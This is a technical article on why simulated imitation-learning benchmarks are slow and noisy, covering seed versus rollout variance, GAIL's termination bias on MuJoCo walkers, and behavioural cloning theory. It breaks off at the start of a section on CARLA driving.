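# Why realistic simulated benchmarks for imitation learning are slow and unreliable, and what that costs research

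## How imitation learning is tested in simulators, and where time and noise enter

Imitation learning trains a machine to act from recorded demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward function, which is a rule for scoring behaviour. For example, someone steers a robot arm through a task a few dozen or a few hundred times while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. A learning algorithm then turns the recordings into a policy, a function that takes in what the agent observes and returns what it does next. The policy is now almost always a neural network. Reward learning first infers a reward function from demonstrations or from people's comparisons between pairs of behaviours, then trains a policy to score well under it. Both approaches exist because many goals, such as driving considerately, are much harder to specify than the score of a chess game.

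Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, treats imitation as supervised learning, predicting the action the demonstrator took at each recorded moment. Adversarial imitation adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The agent earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. The two train in alternation, so the discriminator becomes harder to fool as the agent improves. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Unlike cloning, which needs only the recordings, adversarial methods also need an environment, usually a simulator, where the agent can practise throughout training.

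### Why researchers run the policy

Testing a policy trained by behavioral cloning can take little compute. Researchers keep some demonstrations out of training, run the policy on each recorded moment, and measure how far its action is from the demonstrator's. In most of machine learning, a low error on held-out data is enough to show that a model works.

Testing a policy on recorded demonstrations doesn't show how well it will perform, because the demonstrations contain only situations that the demonstrator got into. Once the policy is in control, its own mistakes affect what it observes next. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns from a human driver. A driver who is braking usually goes on braking, so in the recordings the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. If the learned policy then brakes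 once by mistake on the road, it keeps braking because its previous action was to brake.

Suppose a policy disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε of steps, in episodes of T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about Tε of them per episode. When each mistake can push it into unfamiliar situations, the worst case grows to T²ε. With one error per thousand steps and episodes of 100 steps, the first figure is 0.1 mistakes per episode and the second is 10. Many tasks are forgiving and stay far below the worst case, but the held-out error isn't enough to tell whether a given task is one of them.

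Error on held-out demonstrations can be a poor guide to how well a policy performs on a robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared this error with success in 930 runs of a low-cost robot arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. Among five model types trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error tended to perform worse on the robot. The type with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs, mostly because the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal that failure because the demonstrator always moved. Part of the reversal is an artefact, because Cowling scored some policies over longer stretches of future movement than others. But two model types scored over the same stretch had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs, respectively.

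Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, found much the same in a simulator. They trained a vision-language-action model, a large robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, to move a chess king between two named squares. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss (the training objective computed on held-out data) was lowest after about 2,000 updates, so choosing a model by that loss would have selected one that never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, while the success rate had risen from zero to 10%.

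Researchers run the policy repeatedly and measure its success rate, the share of runs that complete the task. Each run from start to end is called a rollout, or an episode. On a physical robot, each rollout takes minutes, and someone has to put the objects back. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), these constraints often limit robot manipulation studies to between 10 and 60 trials. Simulators appeal to researchers mainly because they reset the scene automatically.

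### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a group wants to know whether its new method beats an old one on a realistic benchmark, which is a set of tasks in a complex simulator that are meant to resemble real tasks.

Imitation learning needs demonstrations first. Kripner and Straka recorded 261 king moves by hand on their real arm, about half an hour of motion. For the simulator, they wrote a scripted expert that misjudges distances, corrects itself and varies its tempo, and it produced about 11,400 episodes. Chance already affects which demonstrations end up in the set and how clean they are. Comparing two methods on the same recordings removes an unfair advantage, but another set might have favoured the other method.

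Training usually takes the most computer time. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) logged it for six versions of one vision-language-action model on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. A single training run took between 174 and 509 GPU-hours, or roughly 44 to 127 hours on four data-centre GPUs. Each run also depends on a training seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so one method gives different policies with different seeds, and the difference can be large. Cowling trained a small vision-language-action model four times on the same 200 demonstrations, and the four policies got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, though their held-out errors differed by about 1%. Averaging over several training runs would reduce this noise, but three runs of the largest RoboTwin model would occupy the same four GPUs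 for 16 days, and Ma and colleagues trained each version once.

During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at particular moments. Saving them takes few resources, but somebody has to choose one, and neighbouring checkpoints can behave quite differently. In one of Kripner and Straka's runs, the checkpoint at about 149,000 updates succeeded in 29% of trials and the one at 165,000 in 49%. When they restarted from the earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate to zero over the same stretch, the resulting policy succeeded in 60%.

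The rollouts then take hours. Ma and colleagues needed roughly 4 to 11 hours on four GPUs for each batch of 5,000 episodes. Better engineering can shorten this a good deal. The software in *vla-eval* (2026) runs episodes in parallel, and it cut the time for 2,000 episodes of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, from 14 hours to about 18 minutes. Noise is harder to remove. It arises because objects start in different places and many current policies draw their actions partly at random. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the random draw of actions alone changed a fixed checkpoint's success rate by 2 to 3% on a simulated kitchen task, with the same scenes each time. Even fixing every seed doesn't guarantee a repeatable score. *WorldToken* (2026) reports three evaluations of each of 50 policies on the same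 1,150 episodes with the same seeds. The highest and lowest of the three scores typically differed by 1.4 points, and by 4.1 in the worst case.

Last, the group averages all the results into one success rate per method and compares the two rates. This makes the methods easy to rank, but the averages don't show why a rollout failed.

### How the noise adds up

The randomness sits at two levels, and a short formula keeps them apart. Give each training seed's policy its own true success rate p, the share it would reach over endless rollouts. These rates scatter around the method's mean with variance σ². Each rollout is then a coin toss that comes up "success" with probability p, which has variance p(1 − p). With K training seeds and n rollouts for each, the variance of the average score is

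Var = σ² / K + average of p(1 − p) / (K × n)

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) derive the general version for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a given reward. The formula assumes that the seeds are independent of one another and that rollouts of the same policy are too.

Suppose a method has a mean success rate of 70% and a standard deviation between seeds of 8 percentage points, and is tested with three seeds and 50 rollouts per seed. The seed term of the variance is 0.08² / 3 = 0.00213. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.08² = 0.2036, and dividing it by the 150 rollouts gives a rollout term of 0.00136. The two terms add up to 0.00349, and the square root of that sum, the standard error, is about 5.9 points. Ten times as many rollouts would shrink only the rollout term, so the standard error would still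 be about 4.8 points, and even unlimited rollouts would only reduce it to 4.6.

| Training seeds | Rollouts per seed | Total rollouts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 25 | 150 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 1.9 |

Spreading the same 1,500 rollouts over thirty seeds instead of three cuts the error by more than half, but it takes far more compute. At the rates Ma and colleagues logged for their smallest model, going from 50 to 500 rollouts for each of three seeds takes around 5 GPU-hours, while going from three seeds to thirty takes about 4,700. In this example, adding rollouts is quicker but reduces only the smaller source of noise. Reducing the larger source, variation between seeds, requires repeating training, the slowest step.

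A comparison between two methods is noisier still, because both averages vary. If each has a standard error of 5.9 points, their difference has one of about 8.4, and a gap would need to reach some 16 points to pass the usual 95% threshold. (Tests that pair rollouts from identical starting scenes can reduce the part of this noise that comes from rollouts.) Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes the 8-point spread is known. A group with three scores has to estimate the spread from them, and the standard correction for so small a sample widens the 95% interval around a single method's average to roughly 25 points either way. In *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, the measured half-width of the interval fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five.

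Variation between training runs is harder to see when a study uses only one seed. Kripner and Straka ran 1,000 trials per model, which gives each success rate an interval of about 3 percentage points either way. That interval doesn't account for how much the score would change if they trained the model again, and they list the single training run per setting as a limitation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot-hand research, notes that the Colosseum benchmark used one training seed and one evaluation seed per method and reported no intervals.

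How realistic is a spread of 8 points? For averages over many tasks it looks too high:

- Three training runs of each of two models in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) had standard deviations of about 0.4 points on LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant of LIBERO.
- In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), the figure over three seeds ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 points on twelve kitchen tasks, and all three seeds ranked the four models in the same order.
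- Five seeds in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) varied by 1.2 to 1.5 points. With about 1,000 rollouts per model, rollout noise alone would produce nearly that much.

If the spread is 1.5 points instead, extra rollouts are worthwhile. With three seeds, the formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points at 50 rollouts per seed and 1.5 points at 500.

Still, researchers cannot assume that the spread between training runs will be small. *WorldToken* also compares two training seeds for each of 25 configurations. The two success rates differed by under 2% of their average in the median configuration and by 25% in the worst. The spread also depends on the method. On the robot arm that Cowling used, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports no detectable difference between trained models of one policy type, but another type was hard to reproduce from seed to seed. Reinforcement learning,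 which adversarial imitation uses inside its training loop, can vary far more. Bjorck and colleagues found a simulated walking task on which a few runs never learned to walk, and the variance between runs was about forty times the variance between episodes of one run. A researcher therefore cannot know whether training runs or test episodes contribute more noise without first repeating the training several times.

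### Three charges against realistic benchmarks

In *DERAIL* (2020), Pedro Freire, Adam Gleave, Sam Toyer and Stuart Russell argued that the complex simulated benchmarks used in reward and imitation learning are slow, unreliable and unable to isolate failures. They proposed complementing these benchmarks with small diagnostic tasks, each built to test one ability or one known flaw.

Freire and colleagues argued by analogy with software testing, likening their small tasks to unit tests, which check one small piece of code, rather than end-to-end tests, which drive the whole system as a user would. They cited a testing textbook and a 2015 post by Mike Wacker on Google's testing blog. A 2020 post on the same blog repeats Wacker's verdict that end-to-end tests are often slow, unreliable and difficult to debug, and describes a project where they ran slowly and failed for reasons unrelated to the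 code, such as corrupted test data. It also reports that the end-to-end tests found issues the unit tests had missed.

Some problems in simulated evaluation are familiar from software testing. When Ma and colleagues evaluated one of their RoboTwin models, a component became inaccessible and spoiled 19 of the 50 tasks in one batch. Two repair runs extended the job from four hours to nine.

The word "unreliable" only partly fits these benchmarks. A software test is unreliable when the same program passes today and fails tomorrow, and rerunning it helps to show which result to believe. Rollout noise is unreliability of this kind, because the same trained policy can score differently each time it is evaluated. Seed noise comes from the training method, which produces a different policy from each seed. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 80%, the benchmark may have measured both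 correctly, and the mistake is to treat either number as a property of the method. A small diagnostic task would remove seed noise only if training on that task happened to be more stable, but it would certainly make it practical to run thirty seeds.

The third charge depends partly on what researchers choose to record. Cowling logged whether the arm had started moving, and that one extra label accounted for nearly all of the gap between 38% and 73%. When their model succeeded in only 48% of episodes on a humanoid benchmark, Ma and colleagues had to go through videos of failures and compare the commanded joint angles with the measured ones. In one rollout, the hand stopped 20 to 30 centimetres short of the object even though the joints had followed their commands closely, which suggested that the fault was in the policy rather than the controller. The comparison didn't show what in the training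 had produced such a policy.

Freire and colleagues ran experiments only on their own small tasks. The results show what those tasks can detect, but not how slow, noisy or opaque complex, realistic simulators are. Evidence on that has to come from tests of those simulators.

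## The MuJoCo walking tasks: high scores that did not measure imitation

For several years, the standard test of a new imitation algorithm was whether it could get a simulated robot to walk. The robots run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d a pair of legs, HalfCheetah a flat two-legged runner, Ant a four-legged body and Humanoid a full figure with arms. At each step the policy receives a list of numbers describing the body's position and motion, 11 of them for Hopper and 376 for Humanoid, and returns between 3 and 17 motor commands. The task's reward function gives points for moving forward, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Every robot except HalfCheetah also gets a bonus for each step it stays up, and its episode ends early if it falls.

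The MuJoCo walking tasks let researchers grade imitation automatically. Researchers train a demonstrator by reinforcement learning on the task's reward and record some of its episodes. They then train an imitator on those episodes without showing it the reward, which they use afterwards to score it. A score close to the demonstrator's counts as successful imitation, although it measures how far and how long the robot walked. Besides skill at imitation, the results depended on the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls and on how much data researchers gave to behavioural cloning.

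### The 2016 result

Ho and Ermon (2016) wrote in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that behavioral cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data because its errors compound. Their method, GAIL, instead tries to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Only one policy produces any given occupancy measure, so an exact match would recover the demonstrator's policy.

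In each round of training on the walkers, Ho and Ermon ran the policy for 50,000 simulated steps, updated the discriminator and made a deliberately small change to the policy. They trained for 500 rounds on most walkers (25 million steps) and 1,500 on Humanoid (75 million).

Cloning and GAIL learned from the same recordings, each with about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows their average scores as a percentage of the demonstrator's, by number of recordings.

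| Task | Cloning, 4 | Cloning, 11 | Cloning, 25 | GAIL, 4 | GAIL, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 29 | 95 | 101 | 100 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 89 | 24 | 73 | 102 |
| HalfCheetah | −11 | 14 | 83 | 101 | 108 |
| Ant | 38 | 73 | 77 | 75 | 98 |

On Humanoid, cloning reached 15% of the demonstrator's score with 80 recordings and 59% with 240, while GAIL exceeded the demonstrator in both cases. These large gaps made GAIL the method to beat. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls it the best-known work of its kind and perhaps one of the most influential, and lists several methods that use the same setting.

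In the table, cloning scored 89% on Walker2d with 11 recordings but 24% with 25. More data shouldn't make a method that much worse, so the most likely explanation is chance variation between training runs. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven trained policies on their four simplest tasks, but for the walkers they mention only an average over 50 episodes. If each score comes from a single policy, it is fully exposed to the variation between training seeds, and readers can't estimate that variation from the table.

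### A reward with a built-in sign

Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon defined D the other way round, so their formula looks different but is equivalent.) GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D), but many later implementations use log D. Both rise as D rises, so both seem to reward the agent for acting more like the demonstrator.

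The two rewards have different signs, however. Because D and 1 − D both lie between 0 and 1, log D is always negative and −log(1 − D) is always positive. This wouldn't matter if every episode had the same length, but an episode ends when the robot falls, which amounts to a reward of zero for every remaining step. Zero is the worst possible reward under −log(1 − D) and the best possible one under log D.

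Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for everything, and each step's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before (0.99 is a standard discount factor). With the reward −log(1 − D), the agent receives 0.69 per step before discounting, for a total of 12.6 if it falls after 20 steps and 69.3 if it stays up for all 1,000. With log D, the totals are −12.6 and −69.3, so the agent does best by falling over as soon as possible. The reward therefore pushes the agent to prolong or end episodes regardless of what the demonstrator did, which is called termination bias.

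Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* with a task small enough to check by hand. It has a start state, a middle state and a goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode. The demonstrator goes from start to middle to goal. Another agent might go back from the middle to the start once before reaching the goal. A good reward function should prefer the direct route.

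A perfectly trained discriminator compares how often the two make each move. The move from start to middle is half of the demonstrator's moves and half of the looping agent's, so D is 1/2. The move from middle to goal is half of the demonstrator's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so D is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. The demonstrator never moves back to the start, so D is 0 there. With natural logarithms, the three rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount of 0.99, the totals are

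Direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

Loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop earns a higher total reward, even though the discriminator gives the backward move the lowest reward it can. The direct route would earn more only if the reward for the first move were under about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63%. Kostrikov and colleagues give the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same number, so the totals become 0.77 for the direct route and 1.06 for the loop, and the loop still earns more.

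Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) examined how general this problem is in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They assumed a discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward whenever the agent copies the demonstrator and zero otherwise. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect that reward once, or alternate forever between a wrong move and a right one. With discount γ, looping gives at least as much discounted reward as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means γ must be at least about 0.618. Practical values of γ are close to 1, so in theory an always-positive reward is unsuitable for almost any task in which the agent should finish quickly.

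The walkers are the opposite kind of task, because a good walker stays up for the whole episode. An always-positive reward favors longer episodes, so it encourages the policy to stay up even before the discriminator has seen any demonstrations.

### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the assumption that nothing follows the end of an episode. When an episode ends, the agent enters an artificial "absorbing" state and stays there. They represent this state as an observation with every number set to zero, plus an extra number that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else. They process the demonstrations the same way. The discriminator can then learn whether the demonstrator tends to end up in the absorbing state, and the agent collects the resulting reward for every step after the episode ends.

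In the three-state task, the demonstrator and the agent both end up in the absorbing state, so a discriminator that couldn't tell them apart would give a reward of 0.69 per step there. With the other rewards unchanged, the direct route is now worth 69.7 and the loop 69.0. An agent that finishes sooner starts collecting the absorbing state's reward sooner, which outweighs what it could gain by looping. On a walker, a good demonstrator rarely falls, so the discriminator learns that the absorbing state is typical of the agent. Under log D, falling then brings a continuing penalty instead of ending the penalties.

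The absorbing-state fix can fail when episodes can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues used small grid worlds, including one with four coloured doors where opening any door ends the episode but only the red one counts as success. They argued that an agent can match the demonstrator's time in the absorbing state without opening the right door. In their experiments (three seeds), both the absorbing-state method and GAIL with log D settled on inferior policies in tasks of this kind.

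### How much of the score came from the sign

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the always-positive reward on Hopper without any demonstrations. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent earned the same reward at each step and its only incentive was to keep the episode going. It scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the demonstrator's score and more than behavioural cloning scored. Hopper's bonus for staying up is 1 per step, so a robot that stood still for a full episode would also score about 1,000.

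This makes a low score on Hopper hard to interpret. An algorithm that reaches a third of the demonstrator's performance may have learned nothing from the demonstrations. A score near 100% is better evidence, since the untrained discriminator scored far below that.

The problem affected comparisons between reward functions more. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), Wang and Li trained GAIL with eight reward functions, using five demonstrations and five seeds for each. The table gives scores for five of the eight functions, scaled so that 1 is the demonstrator's level.

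| Reward | Sign | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | positive | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| D | positive | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| e to the power D | positive, at least 1 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| log D | negative | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 |

HalfCheetah is a useful control because its episodes never end early, so the sign of the reward can't favor longer or shorter episodes. All five rewards do equally well on it. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, which can fall, log D fails completely. A researcher who saw only those three tasks might conclude that −log(1 − D) helps an agent learn far more from demonstrations than log D does.

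The reward in the last row comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL. It can be positive or negative, but it still fails on the falling robots. Kostrikov and colleagues had described how this can happen. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so D is low and the reward is mostly negative. The agent then learns to end episodes early before it can learn to walk.

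The exponential reward is always positive but still fails on Ant, so a positive sign isn't enough either. Wang and Li suspect that this reward does harm early in training because it is at least 1 even for behaviour that looks nothing like the demonstrator's. The discriminator therefore does contribute something on these tasks, and the good scores at the top of the table don't come only from rewarding the agent for staying upright.

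Wang and Li concluded that −log(1 − D) is good enough for typical control tasks and that the bias towards survival may be less widespread than people had thought. But their tasks could hardly have revealed that bias, because staying up is part of the goal for the robots that can fall, and HalfCheetah's episodes have a fixed length. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found a task where the bias matters, in which a simulated robot arm must reach a block in as few steps as possible. With 600 human demonstrations, an agent trained using −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state failed completely, while their corrected method learned quickly.

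The cleanest comparison is in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), for which a Google team trained hundreds of thousands of agents. The team tested the competing rewards with and without the absorbing state on five tasks where episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to be better: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid, and a task where a robot hand turns a pen and the episode ends if the hand drops it. Without the absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards. With it, that advantage disappeared. The AIRL reward then did best in every environment with demonstrations from a trained agent, log D was only marginally behind, and −log(1 − D) did worse on Humanoid and the pen task.

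Orsini and colleagues inferred that, without the absorbing state, "the reward bias and not actual imitation" largely drove learning. They also pointed out that the proofs behind GAIL, which show that these rewards bring the agent's behaviour closer to the demonstrator's, assume that all episodes have the same length. On most of the walkers, episode lengths vary.

A three-state example and some arithmetic were enough to show that the reward could favour the wrong behaviour, and replacing the discriminator with a constant showed that this bias affected scores. Yet two years passed between GAIL and the paper by Kostrikov and colleagues, probably because the bias produced good scores on the walkers, so nobody had a reason to investigate. Freire and colleagues later built their small EarlyTerm tasks to expose this flaw directly. Measuring how far the bias had distorted comparisons took much more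 computation. By the estimate of Kostrikov and colleagues, GAIL could need up to 25 million environment steps for one training run, and a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm cut this to about 10 million. Their own method reduced it by a further factor of about ten, mostly by reusing old experience.

### How hard are the walkers to imitate?

Behavioural cloning has no learned reward and so no termination bias, which means its poor scores relative to GAIL need a separate explanation. The usual one was compounding error, whose worst case grows as T²ε, where ε is the clone's error rate on the demonstrator's states and T is the length of an episode. Until its first mistake, the clone is only in situations that the demonstrator also gets into, so its chance of making that mistake at any given step is at most about ε. Afterwards it may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it gets every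 remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes. Adding this up over the T steps at which the first mistake could happen gives T × ε × T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that tasks with only three states are enough to reach this worst case.

But if the learner can copy the demonstrator almost exactly, ε is close to zero and there is little error to compound. Spencer and colleagues argued that this is true of the walkers. They distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner's network can represent the demonstrator's policy, so enough data and training will bring the error close to zero. In the hard regime, the network can't represent the policy and the demonstrator never visits some of the states the learner might reach, so only further questions to the demonstrator can prevent compounding. In the "Goldilocks" regime between them, the learner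 can't copy the demonstrator exactly, but the demonstrations include at least some visits to every state the learner might reach, so practice in a simulator can replace further questions.

On paper, the walking tasks look like an easy case for imitation learning. The demonstrator is a neural network that receives the same inputs as the learner and controls the same body in the same simulator. The learner therefore has access to everything the demonstrator reacts to, which is rarely true when the demonstrator is a human driver.

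Spencer and colleagues tested this with plain cloning on 25 demonstrations and averaged the results over seven seeds. The last column gives Ho and Ermon's result for cloning with the same number of demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | Cloning as share of demonstrator | Same share in Ho and Ermon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,554 ± 216 | 3,258 ± 396 | 92% | 95% |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 97% | 24% |
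| HalfCheetah | 4,487 ± 164 | 4,605 ± 143 | 103% | 83% |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 80% | 77% |

Cloning comes close to the demonstrator's score on three of the four tasks. Spencer and colleagues describe it as within the demonstrator's margin of error in nearly every case, which slightly overstates the result. Its scores on Hopper and Walker2d fall slightly outside that margin, and its score on Ant falls inside mainly because the demonstrator's own scores vary so much. Their table also leaves out Humanoid, where cloning had done worst.

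More surprisingly, Ho and Ermon's cloning had already done about as well on Hopper and Ant in 2016 with 25 recordings, and fairly well on HalfCheetah. The only large difference is on Walker2d, where their own scores are erratic. So the walkers were never very hard for cloning, given enough demonstrations. GAIL's large lead came mostly from the smaller datasets, Humanoid and the erratic Walker2d scores.

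One of the extra experiments by Spencer and colleagues suggests that some compounding does occur. When they also showed the policy its own previous action, the information that misled their imaginary braking car, the average score fell from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant. This is weak evidence because the scores varied widely, by 1,491 and 1,968.

### Every twentieth step

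Ho and Ermon kept only every 20th step of their recordings, which reduced an episode of up to 1,000 steps to about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov and colleagues did the same and explained that it was meant to make the task harder. They wrote that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it is given full recordings, but they gave no figures. Orsini and colleagues, following earlier work, thinned their demonstrations in the same way in 2021.

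Thinning four recordings leaves about 200 examples. Ho and Ermon held back 30% of them to decide when to stop training, so cloning had to learn to control a running robot from around 140. GAIL had all 200, plus 25 million steps of practice in simulation, or 125,000 for every recorded example. The comparison is legitimate if demonstrations are scarce and simulated practice is unlimited, but readers need to know that GAIL had this extra practice.

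The final score also can't show why cloning failed. A policy trained on 140 examples may be undertrained and predict the demonstrator's actions badly. Or it may predict them well on familiar states but then drift away from those states, which is compounding error. The error on held-out demonstrations would help separate the two, since it should be high in the first case and low in the second, but Ho and Ermon reported only the final scores.

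Spencer and colleagues offer another explanation, reporting that stronger optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results when they repeated experiments in which others had found cloning weak. Their networks had two layers of 512 units and trained for 20 million optimisation steps. Ho and Ermon's had two layers of 100 units and trained until the held-out error stopped falling, a rule that can end training too early. Thinning, network size and training length all differ between the setups, and neither group varied them one at a time. Thinning is probably the main reason for the near-zero scores with four recordings. Undertraining or an unlucky seed explains the Walker2d results better, because cloning did well there with 11 thinned recordings and badly with 25.

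There is still a good argument for testing on scarce data. Demonstrations take people's time, and Ho and Ermon's central claim was that GAIL needs few of them. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) attributes cloning's difficulty to a lack of information about what the demonstrator would do in states missing from the recordings. For tasks with T steps and a finite number of states |S|, known theory guarantees only that the clone's shortfall is at most the smaller of T and |S|T²/N, up to a constant, where N is the number of demonstrations. When N is small, this bound allows the clone to lose all of the demonstrator's reward. An adversarial agent can practise in the missing states and learn which actions lead back to recorded ones.

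HalfCheetah supports this argument, because termination bias can't have helped GAIL there. With four thinned recordings, GAIL matched the demonstrator, while cloning did worse than a random policy. More recently, *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reports successful imitation on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d from 100 state-action pairs, a tenth of one full episode. Adversarial methods therefore do seem to have an advantage when there is very little data.

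Still, thinning is an odd way to simulate a shortage of data. Someone who guides a robot through a task once produces a continuous recording, and saving all of it is no harder than saving a twentieth. The discarded 95% holds less information than its size suggests, because neighbouring steps are similar, but cloning can still learn from it. One or two complete episodes would be closer to what a researcher with little data has.

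The walker scores also don't measure what adversarial methods can do that cloning can't. Cloning needs the demonstrator's actions, but Orsini and colleagues found that a discriminator shown only states did almost as well as one shown states and actions. This matters for learning from video, which doesn't record motor commands. AIRL was designed to learn a reward function that could be reused when the environment changed. A method could be the best available for either purpose and still only tie with cloning on Hopper.

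### When cloning is enough

Later theory has narrowed the gap between cloning and methods that can question the demonstrator during training. Foster and colleagues studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how small a probability it gave to the demonstrator's actual action. They assumed that the learner's set of candidate policies, Π, includes the demonstrator's. For a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same state, and a learner that uses one network at every step, they proved that the shortfall after n demonstrations is at most about

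T × log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. This grows in proportion to the length of the episode, while the older analysis gave T².

The older argument estimates the error at a single step and then assumes that each mistake ruins the rest of the episode. Foster and colleagues look at whole episodes. If a candidate policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a typical episode, a complete recording will probably contain evidence against it. After n recordings, the chance that the surviving candidate departs during an episode is about log|Π| / n, however long the episode is. A departure can lose at most the whole episode's reward, T. Using a separate policy for each step brings back the quadratic growth, because each policy is then trained on only one step per recording.

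They also proved that, without further assumptions, no method that questions the demonstrator can improve on this. In an experiment on Walker2d, they varied episode length and adjusted the scores for it. The gap between the clone's adjusted scores and the demonstrator's didn't grow as episodes got longer.

The assumptions fit the walkers much better than they fit human demonstrators, who act inconsistently and use information that the robot's sensors may miss. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when demonstrators act partly at random. They also expect that the instability practitioners see in cloning is real, and that current theory is too coarse to explain it.

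Recent experiments suggest that final scores on the easier walkers no longer separate good methods. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with cloning, GAIL and a newer adversarial method, using 64 demonstrations and three seeds. The new algorithm only matches the best of the others on Hopper and Walker2d, and clearly beats them only on Humanoid. But it needs much less practice. On Hopper it reaches its best performance after about 60,000 steps, compared with 210,000 for the newer adversarial method. Ho and Ermon had allowed 25 million steps for the same robot. These tasks can therefore still measure how quickly methods learn, even if most of them reach the top score.

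Researchers credited their algorithms with two things that the walking tasks couldn't establish. On robots that can fall, much of the advantage of −log(1 − D) over other rewards came from its always being positive, but researchers took its success as evidence that the discriminator had learned a good reward. They also took GAIL's lead over cloning as evidence that it had overcome compounding error, though the lead was largest when cloning had a few hundred examples and mostly shrank as recordings were added. GAIL did learn from demonstrations, and with very few of them it learned much more than cloning, but the scores didn't distinguish that learning from the other causes of its success.

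Spencer and colleagues proposed that researchers share one fixed set of demonstrations or one demonstrator, and that benchmarks have adjustable difficulty, including settings where the learner can't copy the demonstrator exactly. They would compare a new method with carefully tuned cloning as the lower baseline and a method that can query the demonstrator as the upper one, instead of with a random policy and the demonstrator. Most importantly, they would replace the task's reward with a direct measure of imitation, which runs the trained policy and checks at each state it reaches whether it does what the demonstrator would have done. A Hopper that had learned only to stand still would score about 1,000 under the usual reward, but this check would show within a few steps that it wasn't imitating the demonstrator.

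## CARLA driving: the same model trained twelve times

Ho and Ermon's erratic cloning scores on Walker2d looked like chance variation between training runs, but their table gives no way to check. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) measured that variation directly for simulated driving in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained one behavioural cloning model twelve times and changed only the training seed. The twelve models' success rates varied even though all of them learned from the same recordings, but how much they varied depends on how one reads the published figures.

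### The simulator and the benchmark

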